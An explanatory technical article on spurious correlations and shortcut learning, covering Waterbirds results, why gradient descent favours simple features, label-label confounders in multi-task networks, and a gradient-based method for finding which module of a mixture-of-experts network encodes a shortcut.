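# Finding which module of a neural network encodes a spurious correlation

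## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and modules

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the data and a label. The link does not come from the mechanism that produces the label, and it can change between datasets. A neural network trained on data with such a link may come to rely on the feature, and its accuracy then drops wherever the link is weaker or reversed. Some networks consist of modules, each with its own parameters and output, and learn several tasks at once. In these networks, one can ask which module encodes the spurious feature and which task relies on it.

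The usual example is a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels a commercial image tagger gave to three photographs. For cows on an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another beach photograph the only animal label was "mammal".

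"Recognition in Terra Incognita" also measures the effect on a larger set of images, taken by 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten of the locations mislabeled 19.06% of new images from those ten and 41.04% of images from locations it had never seen, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at the unseen locations, so the scenery around the animal cannot be the whole explanation (lighting and camera type also differ by location). Each camera location is an example of an environment, which is a subset of the data in which the spurious correlation has a particular strength.

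### What makes a correlation spurious

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give a definition that works for several tasks at once. Suppose a set of factors $\mathbb{F}$ generates each image: the animal's shape, its color, the ground, the light. The factors are latent, meaning that the dataset does not list them. For a task $t$ with label $Y_t$, some subset $\mathbb{F}_t^C$ of core factors fixes the label:

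$$P(Y_t \mid \mathbb{F}) = P(Y_t \mid \mathbb{F}_t^C).$$

The other factors are non-causal for the task and add no information about the label once we know the core factors. For example, changing the background from meadow to sand does not change the label "cow".

Grass predicts cows in pictures because of a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. For example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime, though neither causes the other. For the cows, the confounder might be the region the pictures come from, since dairy country has both cows and grass. In a dataset from another region, the correlation may disappear.

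A core feature is one that still predicts the label when the spurious correlation is gone. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious correlation. The correlation is a property of the data, so it can exist without any model having learned a shortcut from it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey meant to organize the field's terminology, makes the same distinction. It also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks spending time on water, from those that careless sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature appearing on every waterbird photograph in a collection.

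According to the survey, whether a correlation is spurious also does not depend on its strength. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used a collection of skin images in which 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, show a colored patch stuck to the patient's skin. Every case with a patch in that collection is therefore benign, even though the patch is irrelevant to cancer.

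Whether a correlation is spurious also depends on the task. The pasture is a shortcut if the task is to name the animal, but if the task is to name the scene, it is the core feature and the cow is the shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports similar results for predicting the bird and predicting the background on the same bird-and-background dataset.

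This matters a great deal once one network does both jobs. It has to encode the background, because the scene task needs it, so nobody can fix the animal task by deleting the background from the network. The animal task has to stop relying on information that the network rightly contains. (A label-label confounder, which makes the labels of two tasks correlate, adds to the difficulty.)

The two definitions differ slightly. Hu and colleagues define core factors by the mechanism behind the data, while the survey defines them by the purpose of the task. The two definitions give the same answer for an artificial dataset. In field data the mechanism is usually unknown, so in practice somebody has to decide which factors are core.

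### Groups, worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built what has become the standard test case by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the test set, each class is split evenly between the two background types.

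Combining the label with the spurious feature gives four groups. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports the following counts for them.

| Group | Training images | Share of its class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,518 | 95% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 185 | 5% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 55 | 5% | 642 |
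| Waterbird on water | 1,037 | 95% | 642 |

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists slightly different counts: 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057. Both sets of counts add up to 4,795 images, and the difference is too small to matter.

A rule that classifies each image by its background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, but gets every image in the two small groups wrong. This failure is hard to see in the rule's average accuracy but clear in its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, which is zero.

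Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on the ImageNet collection. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images (weighting the groups by their share of the training data) and 60.0% on the worst group. Its accuracy on the training images was 100% in every group, even the smallest, waterbirds on land, so training accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Detecting it requires held-out data, preferably data in which the correlation differs from training.

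The worst group is usually the waterbirds on land, probably because a land background is stronger evidence of the bird's type than a water background. In the training set, 98% of land backgrounds come with a landbird, while only 85% of water backgrounds come with a waterbird.

Le and colleagues also varied the correlation directly, which comes closer to showing cause and effect. They kept the number of training images fixed and changed the share with mismatched backgrounds. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, accuracy on waterbirds on land was 84% when half the images had mismatched backgrounds, 74% when a quarter did, 46% at the usual 5% and 22% when none did.

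*MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the Waterbirds benchmark are labeled "waterbird", and that some backgrounds already had a bird in them. After correcting both problems, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ordinary training, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. Some of that increase is probably due to the training recipe rather than the labels, since Le and colleagues got 72.9% in 2023 with ordinary training and no such correction. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends on label errors and training settings as well as the shortcut, so comparisons between papers call for some caution.

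### Why training favors simple features

A gradient lists how much a result would change per small change in each of a set of numbers. When a network is trained, the numbers are its parameters and the result is the loss, the penalty for wrong answers. Each training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of examples. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, can use any feature that lowers the loss, and relying on the spurious feature is often the quickest way to lower it.

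*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a small case. Each input is a string of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ when the first two values differ and $-1$ when they match, a function called XOR. Neither value by itself predicts the label, so a network has to combine them. The third value, the spurious feature, equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and a network can use it without combining it with other values.

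The proof follows a two-layer network through training:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the spurious value takes the same sign as that neuron's weight in the output.
2. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar relative rate, but a constant push that also feeds the growth is smaller for them by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, and they fall far behind.
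3. For most of training, the spurious weights are large enough that the network classifies nearly all examples correctly and with confidence. Such examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the XOR weights stop making progress.

As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of training approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. This takes roughly as much training as the same network would need to learn XOR if the third value were uninformative.

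The theorem assumes an extreme correlation, with $\lambda$ shrinking toward zero as $d$ grows, and applies only to two-layer networks. In simulations with $\lambda$ fixed and large enough, several neurons learned XOR later in training while others continued to encode the spurious value, so the network encoded both.

Earlier experiments had pointed in this direction. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on pairs of artificial features whose difficulty they could set, and found that a simpler or more strongly correlated spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. They also worked out by how much, under idealized assumptions. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of examples, and the network already extracts everything that this feature can offer. An example then contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability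 that the network still gives to the wrong label. That probability is $1-p$ for the examples that fit the shortcut, which make up a fraction $p$, and $p$ for the others. The average is $2p(1-p)$. For a network with no shortcut and no knowledge it would be $\tfrac12$, so the gradient toward the core feature shrinks by a factor of

$$4p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.95$, the value for Waterbirds, this factor is 0.19, so the core feature receives about a fifth of the training signal it would otherwise get. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise reports that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label strengthens.

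Networks tend to learn simpler features first, but Qiu and colleagues found exceptions. When features build up in stages, the network learned the core and spurious features concurrently. With unlimited fresh examples, their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. The delay in learning the core feature is harmful when data are limited, as in Waterbirds, which has only 240 images where the bird and background don't match.

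### Represented is not the same as used

A network that misclassifies a waterbird in a forest might have failed to learn what waterbirds look like, or it might have learned this well but relied more on the background. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the activations, which are the numbers that a neuron or module outputs for a given input.

A module represents a feature if someone could recover the feature from the module's activations, for instance by fitting a simple classifier to them. The network uses the feature if changing only that feature would change the network's output.

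Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can learn to tell waterbirds from landbirds and still misclassify them because of the background. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on a matching background. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they put the same birds on plain grey, the network classified 94% correctly even in its weaker class.

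That network was pretrained on ImageNet, so its knowledge of birds may have come from there. A second experiment avoided this problem by training networks without ImageNet. Each image consisted of two stacked pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and something harder below, and the networks learned to classify the lower picture. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on mismatched pairs. A simple classifier, fitted on balanced data to the activations of the last convolutional layer, still recovered the core feature with high accuracy when the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing. At perfect correlation, it failed to do so when the lower picture was a car or a truck, a much harder feature. A network can therefore represent a core feature without using it, but we can't assume that every network does.

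A spurious feature can also be decodable from a module without affecting the network's predictions. For example, a module might output two numbers, one that tracks the bird and one that tracks the background, and the bird predictor might multiply the second by zero. The background can be decoded from the module's output, but replacing a forest with a lake doesn't change the prediction. If the background does affect the prediction through a module, that module's output must contain some information about the background, though it may be in a form too complex for a simple classifier to detect.

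In a network with several tasks, the first situation is normal. Some module should represent the background because the scene task needs it, so finding the background represented in a module is not evidence that the animal task uses it.

### Modules and gates

The architecture that makes these questions easiest to pose is the multi-gate mixture of experts, which Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) singles out its main idea, a separate gating network for each task. All $K$ modules (the "experts") receive the same input $x$, and module $i$ turns it into a list of numbers $\Phi_i(x)$. Each task has its own gate weight for each module and its own predictor $f_t$, which receives the weighted sum:

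$$\hat{Y}_t(x) = f_t\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_{t,i}\,\Phi_i(x)\Big).$$

The gate weight $A_{t,i}$ multiplies module $i$'s output before task $t$ uses it. In an invented example with two tasks, one module tracks animals and the other tracks backgrounds. The animal task has a weight of 0.9 on the animal module and 0.4 on the background module, while the scene task has weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The scene task should rely on the background module, but the animal task's weight of 0.4 on that module could let it use backgrounds as a shortcut.

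This is only a suspicion, for two reasons. Doubling a module's output and halving its gate weights leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of a gate weight means little by itself. The animal predictor also might not use what the background module adds to the sum.

Gates come in two main versions. In the original, as described in *Heterogeneous Multi-task Learning with Expert Diversity* (2021), each task computes new weights for every input using a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. Hu and colleagues instead learn one fixed table of weights for all inputs. Each weight can vary between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a task can draw fully on several modules or on hardly any. The choice affects diagnosis because a gate that reads the input can itself respond to the background, in which case part of the shortcut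 is in the gate, outside every module.

The formula does not require one module to handle animals and another to handle backgrounds. This division of labor, called specialization, may or may not emerge in training.

Most networks have no such modules, so researchers examine other units. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for audio classifiers, examines each layer and reports background correlations from the first convolutional stage onward. Le and colleagues examined single neurons in both of their studies, and in the later one also subnetworks, which are sets of connections that a search procedure selects from a trained network. Each type of unit has a drawback. Layers run in sequence, so switching one off also cuts off everything that depends on it. Neurons are numerous, and a single one may respond to the lesion in one skin image and to the colored patch in the next. A subnetwork depends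 on the procedure that found it, and a different search may select different connections.

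## How learning several tasks together creates shortcuts

A network that classifies both animals and scenes has to keep background information that a network classifying only animals could discard. Its animal predictor therefore receives the background in a readily usable form. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes multi-task networks more prone to shortcuts. They expect the risk to grow with the number of tasks, because each task's core factors are potential shortcuts for all the others.

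Access to the background does no harm as long as the background carries no information about the animal. The background becomes informative when a label-label confounder makes the two labels correlate, as the region might for "cow" and "pasture". The core features of one task then predict the label of the other, whereas an ordinary confounder links a feature directly to a label.

### The best rule in training uses the other task's feature

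Hu and colleagues' Proposition 1 works this out for two tasks, $a$ and $b$. Each label, $Y_a$ or $Y_b$, is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the two labels agree with probability $m$. The label-label confounder sets $m$, so $m$ can differ between datasets. Each task has one core factor, a number that follows a bell curve around its own label. In the simplest version the curves have variance 1:

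$$F_a \sim \mathcal{N}(Y_a, 1), \qquad F_b \sim \mathcal{N}(Y_b, 1).$$

What is the best prediction of $Y_a$ for someone who sees both factors? The probability density of a factor $F$ given its label $Y$ is proportional to $e^{-(F-Y)^2/2}$. Since $Y^2 = 1$, expanding the square leaves $e^{YF}$ times a term that is the same for both labels and cancels. The factor $F_b$ bears on $Y_a$ only through $Y_b$, which equals $Y_a$ with probability $m$. Bayes' rule then gives

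$$P(Y_a = +1 \mid F_a, F_b) \propto e^{F_a}\left[m e^{F_b} + (1-m)e^{-F_b}\right],$$

$$P(Y_a = -1 \mid F_a, F_b) \propto e^{-F_a}\left[m e^{-F_b} + (1-m)e^{F_b}\right].$$

Dividing the first line by the second and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of $Y_a = +1$:

$$2F_a + \ln\frac{m e^{F_b} + (1-m)e^{-F_b}}{m e^{-F_b} + (1-m)e^{F_b}}.$$

(In the last steps of the proof by Hu and colleagues, the ratio is upside down, which would make a positive $F_a$ evidence for $-1$. The slip does not affect their conclusion.)

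When $m = 0.5$, the fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so $F_b$ drops out. For any other $m$, the best prediction depends on $F_b$. In one example, $F_a = 0.3$, which is weak evidence for $+1$, and $F_b = -1$.

| Probability $m$ that the labels agree | Contribution of $F_b$ | Log-odds | $P(Y_a = +1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | −1.42 | −0.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | +1.42 | 2.02 | 0.88 |

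The same two numbers lead to opposite predictions at $m = 0.9$ and $m = 0.1$, though nothing about the core factor has changed.

At $m = 0.9$, the contribution of $F_b$ never exceeds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in either direction, which is the evidence one would get from knowing $Y_b$ for certain. An $F_a$ above 1.1 therefore outweighs any value of $F_b$, so the shortcut causes errors on examples where the core feature is unclear.

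In this model, a rule that uses $F_a$ alone is right 84% of the time, whatever $m$ is. At $m = 0.9$, the best rule that uses both factors is right 89% of the time. If $m$ then changes to 0.1, the same rule is right only 68% of the time. The shortcut is the best rule for the training distribution rather than a training error, so more data from the same source would only reinforce it.

The second half of the proposition covers $m = 0.5$, where the labels are unrelated. In a small sample, two unrelated quantities nearly always correlate a little by chance, and a fitted model puts some weight on that correlation. Hu and colleagues show this for linear regression. Unlike the first problem, this one shrinks as the dataset grows.

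### Single-task networks face the same temptation

The proposition alone does not establish that the label-label confounder is unique to multi-task learning, although Hu and colleagues present it that way. The proposition concerns a predictor with access to both factors, and a single-task network receives the same image, which contains both. The best rule for predicting $Y_a$ from the image is the same whether or not the network also learns task $b$.

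Makino, Geras and Cho (2022) describe essentially the same structure in *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding*. Their example is a set of indoor photographs with two labels, hat and scarf. The season influences both labels, since people wear hats and scarves together in winter, but does not otherwise affect the indoor scene. A visible scarf therefore predicts a hat, but less reliably if the test photographs come from another season.

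Their remedy works at prediction time. It scores each pair of labels by its log-probability given the image, minus the log-probability of that pair in the training data. In its exact form, this removes $m$ from the calculation, and in the worked example it gives $Y_a = +1$ for every $m$. Makino and colleagues use an approximation with an adjustable strength. They tested it on photographs of people and on indoor scenes, reweighting the test images to simulate changes in the label correlation. The larger the change, the more the correction helped. (They chose the best strength for each test distribution, which nobody could do in practice without knowing that distribution.)

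One of their four set-ups, a pair of single-task networks that shared no parameters, showed a very similar pattern. This suggests that separate training does not remove the dependence on the other label.

Joint training may make the problem worse, probably because it makes the shortcut easier to learn. A network trained only to name animals learns to extract the background only because doing so helps it name them. In a shared network, the scene task trains the encoder to extract the background whether or not it helps with naming animals. Experiments are needed to show whether this matters in practice.

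### Two experiments with known factors

Hu and colleagues compared single-task and multi-task training on two artificial datasets in which they knew the core factors of each task. Multi-SEM follows the Gaussian set-up above, with two binary labels that depend on separate factors and agree with different probabilities in the training and test data. In Multi-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the tasks are to name the left digit and the right digit. They divided the left-right pairs of digits between the training and test data without overlap, so the left digit helps to predict the right one in training but is misleading on the test data.

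The multi-task network had one shared encoder and a separate predictor for each task, so there were no modules to compare yet. To measure how much a predictor relied on the wrong factors, they used gradients with respect to the input. For each factor $F$, they added up the size of the derivative of the network's output for the correct label over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{Grad}(F) = \sum_{(x,y)} \left|\frac{\partial f(\Phi(x))[y]}{\partial F}\right|.$$

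The spurious score is the share of this total that falls on non-core factors:

$$\rho_{\text{spur}} = \frac{\sum_{F \in \mathbb{F}^S} \mathrm{Grad}(F)}{\sum_{F \in \mathbb{F}} \mathrm{Grad}(F)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{F}^S$ is the set of factors that are non-core for the task. For the right-digit task, these are the pixels on the left. A score of 0 means that small changes to the left digit have no effect on the output, and a score of 0.5 means that the network is equally sensitive to both sides. (Taking derivatives with respect to modules instead of input factors gives a module-level version.)

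| | Multi-SEM, single-task | Multi-SEM, multi-task | Multi-MNIST, single-task | Multi-MNIST, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

On both datasets, multi-task training lowered held-out accuracy and raised the spurious score, which nearly doubled on Multi-SEM and rose by about a quarter on Multi-MNIST. Training accuracy was slightly higher with multi-task training. This is evidence against the usual explanation that the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions, since either should make the training data harder to fit.

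The differences are modest, though. For the individual digit tasks, the gap in accuracy is 0.028, and Hu and colleagues report a spread of 0.015 to 0.019 around each accuracy. The single-task scores are also well above zero, which is expected if separate training leaves part of the shortcut in place. And a higher score alongside a lower accuracy does not prove that one caused the other. Repeating the comparison with uncorrelated training labels would help, because most of the gap should disappear if the confounder caused it.

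They also increased the number of tasks from two to eight.

| Number of tasks | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task accuracy | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.719 |
| Single-task accuracy | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.827 | 0.797 |
| Multi-task spurious score | 0.328 | 0.391 | 0.475 | 0.594 |
| Single-task spurious score | 0.261 | 0.314 | 0.385 | 0.435 |

The paper labels these results Multi-SEM, but the values for two tasks are those of Multi-MNIST, so it is unclear which dataset they describe.

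Much of the trend appears even without sharing. Multi-task accuracy fell by 12.7 points between two and eight tasks, but single-task accuracy also fell by 7.7 points. The score also tends to rise with the number of tasks because of how it is defined. If the factors are of equal size, a network that used all of them equally would score 0.5 with two tasks and 0.875 with eight, because seven of the eight factors would be non-core. The gap between multi-task and single-task training is better evidence. It grew from 2.8 to 7.8 points in accuracy and from 0.067 to 0.159 in the score, which fits the prediction that more tasks bring more shortcuts.

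### Sharing often helps anyway

Training tasks together can also improve performance, despite the shortcuts it creates. On the five benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used to evaluate their training method, single-task networks did worse than ordinary multi-task networks on three: by 2.5% on Taskonomy (indoor scenes), 2.4% on CityScape (street scenes) and 12.2% on NYUv2 (also indoor scenes). They did 3.3% better on Multi-MNIST. On the fifth benchmark, the film ratings of MovieLens, the two were nearly equal, with single-task training 0.2% ahead in the summary table but slightly behind in the detailed results.

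These benchmarks included some distribution shift, since the test images came from other buildings, cities or types of scene. The benefits of sharing apparently outweighed the harm from any shortcuts. Sharing helped most on NYUv2, which has only 1,449 images, and a second source of training signal should be most valuable when the dataset is small. Within a single network trained on Taskonomy, sharing helped five of the eight tasks and hurt the other three.

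More recently, in *CORE-MTL*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also found that plain multi-task training outperformed single-task networks on 12 of 13 measures across NYUv2 and Cityscapes. *Neural Multivariate Regression* (2025) reports advantages for multi-task learning even on datasets where the correlation between the targets was below 0.01. Tasks can share useful structure, such as edges and shapes, without sharing a confounder.

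Even with these results, the shared networks may still have relied on shortcuts. Wu and colleagues also recolored the Cityscapes images so that each class of object had its own fixed color in training, then swapped the colors between classes for the test. Plain multi-task training scored 0.78 for the overlap between predicted and true regions with the original colors and 0.34 with the swapped ones. Three methods that balance the tasks during training and one that gives each task its own attention over the shared features did little better, scoring 0.35 to 0.36 with the swapped colors.

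The second task in that experiment was depth estimation, and its average absolute error rose from 0.012 to 0.032. The colors marked object classes, not distances, so the depth predictor may have relied on them through the link between an object's class and its distance, which would be a label-label shortcut. But Wu and colleagues did not include single-task networks in this test, so we can't tell whether sharing a network made either task more vulnerable.

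### What tips the balance

The strength of the label correlation matters, as the formula implies. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) varied how often a second label accompanied the main one in training, then tested on data with the relationship inverted. Methods for removing shortcuts helped little at moderate correlations. When 95% of the training cases with the second label also had the main one, most methods improved AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy, by about 5 to 10%. The correlation at which the shortcut became harmful also depended on the feature. For chest X-rays, where the main label was fluid around the lungs and the second was the patient's sex, differences between methods appeared at lower correlations than for artificial confounders.

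The capacity of the shared layer also matters, and can reverse the effect of a second task. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) trained a small linear model on one core and one spurious feature. The spurious feature matched the label in 900 of 1,000 training examples and was less noisy than the core feature. The second task was to reconstruct both features from copies with added noise. Reconstruction gives more weight to features that vary more. Here that was the core feature, and the ideal weights are about 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one.

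Keeping the total weight in the shared layer very small forced the two features to compete for it, and adding the second task raised worst-group accuracy from 64% to 94%. Allowing a hundred times as much weight gave the layer room for both features, so the label predictor could keep using the spurious one, and adding the second task lowered worst-group accuracy from 48% to 0%.

Results on real data were weaker. On Waterbirds, with a pretrained network and no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 80.1% both with and without image reconstruction as a second task. It rose to 83.3% when Kulkarni and colleagues also penalized large activations in the shared layer, but the spread was 3 to 5 points, so the gain could be chance. The synthetic result also depends on the core feature varying more than the spurious one. If the spurious feature varied more, reconstruction would favor it instead.

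### Telling a shortcut from other causes

A drop in accuracy after joint training is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) attributes a similar drop to conflict between the tasks, in which the shared encoder learns a compromise that suits none of them. It cites the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness, which were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.0002. This is weak evidence of conflict, because when gradients are perpendicular, a small step for one task neither helps nor hurts the other. But conflict is still a possible explanation when training accuracy also falls.

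Finding the other task's features in the encoder does not prove that the model uses them as a shortcut either. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that clinical models in earlier tests often encoded a patient's age or sex, but that this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

A more direct test is to change how strongly the network learns the second task and watch the first. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) describes such a test for images of kidney tissue, where one predictor identifies lesions and another identifies the stain used on the slide. The training loss is

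$$\mathcal{L} = \mu_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{lesion}} + \mu_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stain}}.$$

A positive $\mu_2$ rewards the network for encoding the stain, and a negative $\mu_2$ penalizes it. If lesion accuracy rises with $\mu_2$ and falls when $\mu_2$ is negative, the lesion predictor probably relies on the stain. If accuracy doesn't change, the predictor probably doesn't rely on it.

A rise in accuracy with $\mu_2$ does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, because a second task can also raise accuracy by improving the shared features. Running the test on two held-out sets, one with the training correlation and one with it reversed, would separate the two explanations. A shortcut should raise accuracy on the first set and lower it on the second, while better shared features should raise it on both.

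In practice, a reversed set may not exist. *ORCA* (2025) studies a recommender system that predicts both whether a user will click on an item and how long the user will stay. The system predicts too few moderate lengths of stay, which *ORCA* attributes to over-reliance on the click signal. To find the affected cases, the paper assumes that the shortcut is strongest where the click prediction is accurate and the length-of-stay prediction is not. This is plausible, but length of stay can be hard to predict for many other reasons.

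## Comparing each task's gradients to each module

Changing how strongly a network learns one task can show that another task leans on it, but not which part of the network supplies the information. In a network with modules and gates, gradients can narrow this down. The idea comes from two case studies by Hu and colleagues, who compared how each task responds to each module on the training data and on other data. In outline, the procedure is:

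1. Freeze the trained network, so that any change in the results comes from the data.
2. Choose a derivative of each task's output or loss with respect to each module.
3. Compute it for every training example and average, which gives one number per task and module.
4. Do the same on held-out data in which some correlations differ from training.
5. Subtract the training averages from the held-out averages.
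6. Look for a module that a task uses in training and that hurts the same task on the held-out data.

Such a module may encode the shortcut. The procedure requires one forward and one backward pass over each dataset, with no retraining. It cannot detect a confounder that stays the same in the held-out data.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2, because different derivatives answer different questions.

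### Output sensitivity and loss gradients

The predictor for task $t$ receives the weighted sum $S_t(x) = \sum_i A_{t,i}\Phi_i(x)$, where $A_{t,i}$ is the gate weight and $\Phi_i(x)$ the output of module $i$. Suppose the predictor turns this sum into a single score, $f_t(S_t(x))$. The output sensitivity is the average size of the score's derivative with respect to the module's output:

$$U_{t,i} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left\|\frac{\partial f_t(S_t(x))}{\partial \Phi_i(x)}\right\|.$$

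The double bars denote the length of the vector of derivatives, which has one entry for each number in the module's output. Output sensitivity measures how strongly the task's output responds to changes in the module's output. It uses no labels, so it cannot show whether the response makes the answers better or worse.

The loss gradient on the gate weight does use the labels:

$$G_{t,i} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A_{t,i}}.$$

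A negative value means that using slightly more of the module would lower the task's loss, and a positive value means that using slightly less would. Hu and colleagues interpret the gradient this way when they introduce their training method. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) applies the same interpretation to attention heads, the parallel units within a transformer layer.

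By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A_{t,i}} = \left\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial S_t},\, \Phi_i(x) \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first list shows which changes in the sum would raise the loss, and the second is what the module adds to the sum. Leaving out the second list loses the sign. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = \omega x$. Its derivative is $\omega$ whether $x$ is positive or negative, so the derivative alone can't show whether the input pushed the result up or down. Multiplying it by $x$ can.

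The same formula works for networks that have no gates. In *Drop-Then-Recovery*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an imaginary gate, set to 1, to each block of a robot-control model and computed the gradient without changing the model. They then removed the blocks with the smallest gradients and fine-tuned the rest. With 16 of its 18 language blocks removed, one model completed 92.2% of a set of simulated tasks, compared with 91.7% for the full model. When they chose the blocks by parameter size instead, it completed 81.9%. Gate gradients therefore help identify which blocks a task needs, although fine-tuning also let the remaining blocks learn some of what the removed ones did.

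Sun and colleagues average the absolute values of the gradients, which is common in work on shrinking networks. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) did this earlier for attention heads. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) explains that without absolute values, the gradients from different examples can cancel out. A part that helps on half the examples and hurts on the other half would score zero, even though the network uses it. But when we look for a shortcut, we want to measure the balance between helping and hurting, so we should keep the signs.

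Training adjusts each gate weight until the loss stops falling. If a weight settles between 0 and 1, its average loss gradient on the training data is close to zero, however much the task uses the module. Step 6 therefore measures output sensitivity to check whether a task uses a module in training, and the loss gradient to check whether the module hurts performance on held-out data.

If a gate uses a softmax to compute new module weights for each input, the derivative with respect to the softmax's inputs measures whether a module helps more than the current mix of modules, so a useful module can look harmful next to a better one. Taking the derivative with respect to the module's computed weight instead, holding the other weights fixed, avoids this.

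### A worked example with two modules

Suppose a task has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the network has two modules that each output one number, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The network's logit is $z = A_1c_1 + A_2c_2$, where the gate weights $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both at their maximum of 1. The network predicts $+1$ when $z$ is positive. The loss is the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-yz})$.

Module 1 carries the core feature and always outputs $y$. Module 2 carries the spurious feature and outputs $y$ in 90% of training cases but 10% of held-out cases. In the remaining cases, it outputs $-y$.

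The derivative of $z$ with respect to either module's output is that module's gate weight, which is 1. The output sensitivity is therefore 1 for both modules on both datasets, so comparing sensitivities can't distinguish the modules.

The loss gradient for a single case is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_i} = -\,y\,c_i\,\sigma(-yz), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The factor $\sigma(-yz)$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. When the modules agree, $yz = 2$ and this probability is 0.119. When they disagree, $yz = 0$ and it is 0.5. For module 2, the training average is

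$$-0.9 \times 0.119 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = -0.057,$$

and the held-out average is

$$-0.1 \times 0.119 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = +0.438.$$

| | Training | Held-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sensitivity, module 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output sensitivity, module 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate gradient, module 1 | −0.157 | −0.462 | −0.305 |
| Gate gradient, module 2 | −0.057 | +0.438 | +0.495 |

The change of sign exposes module 2. In training, the task would benefit from more of it, and on the held-out data from less.

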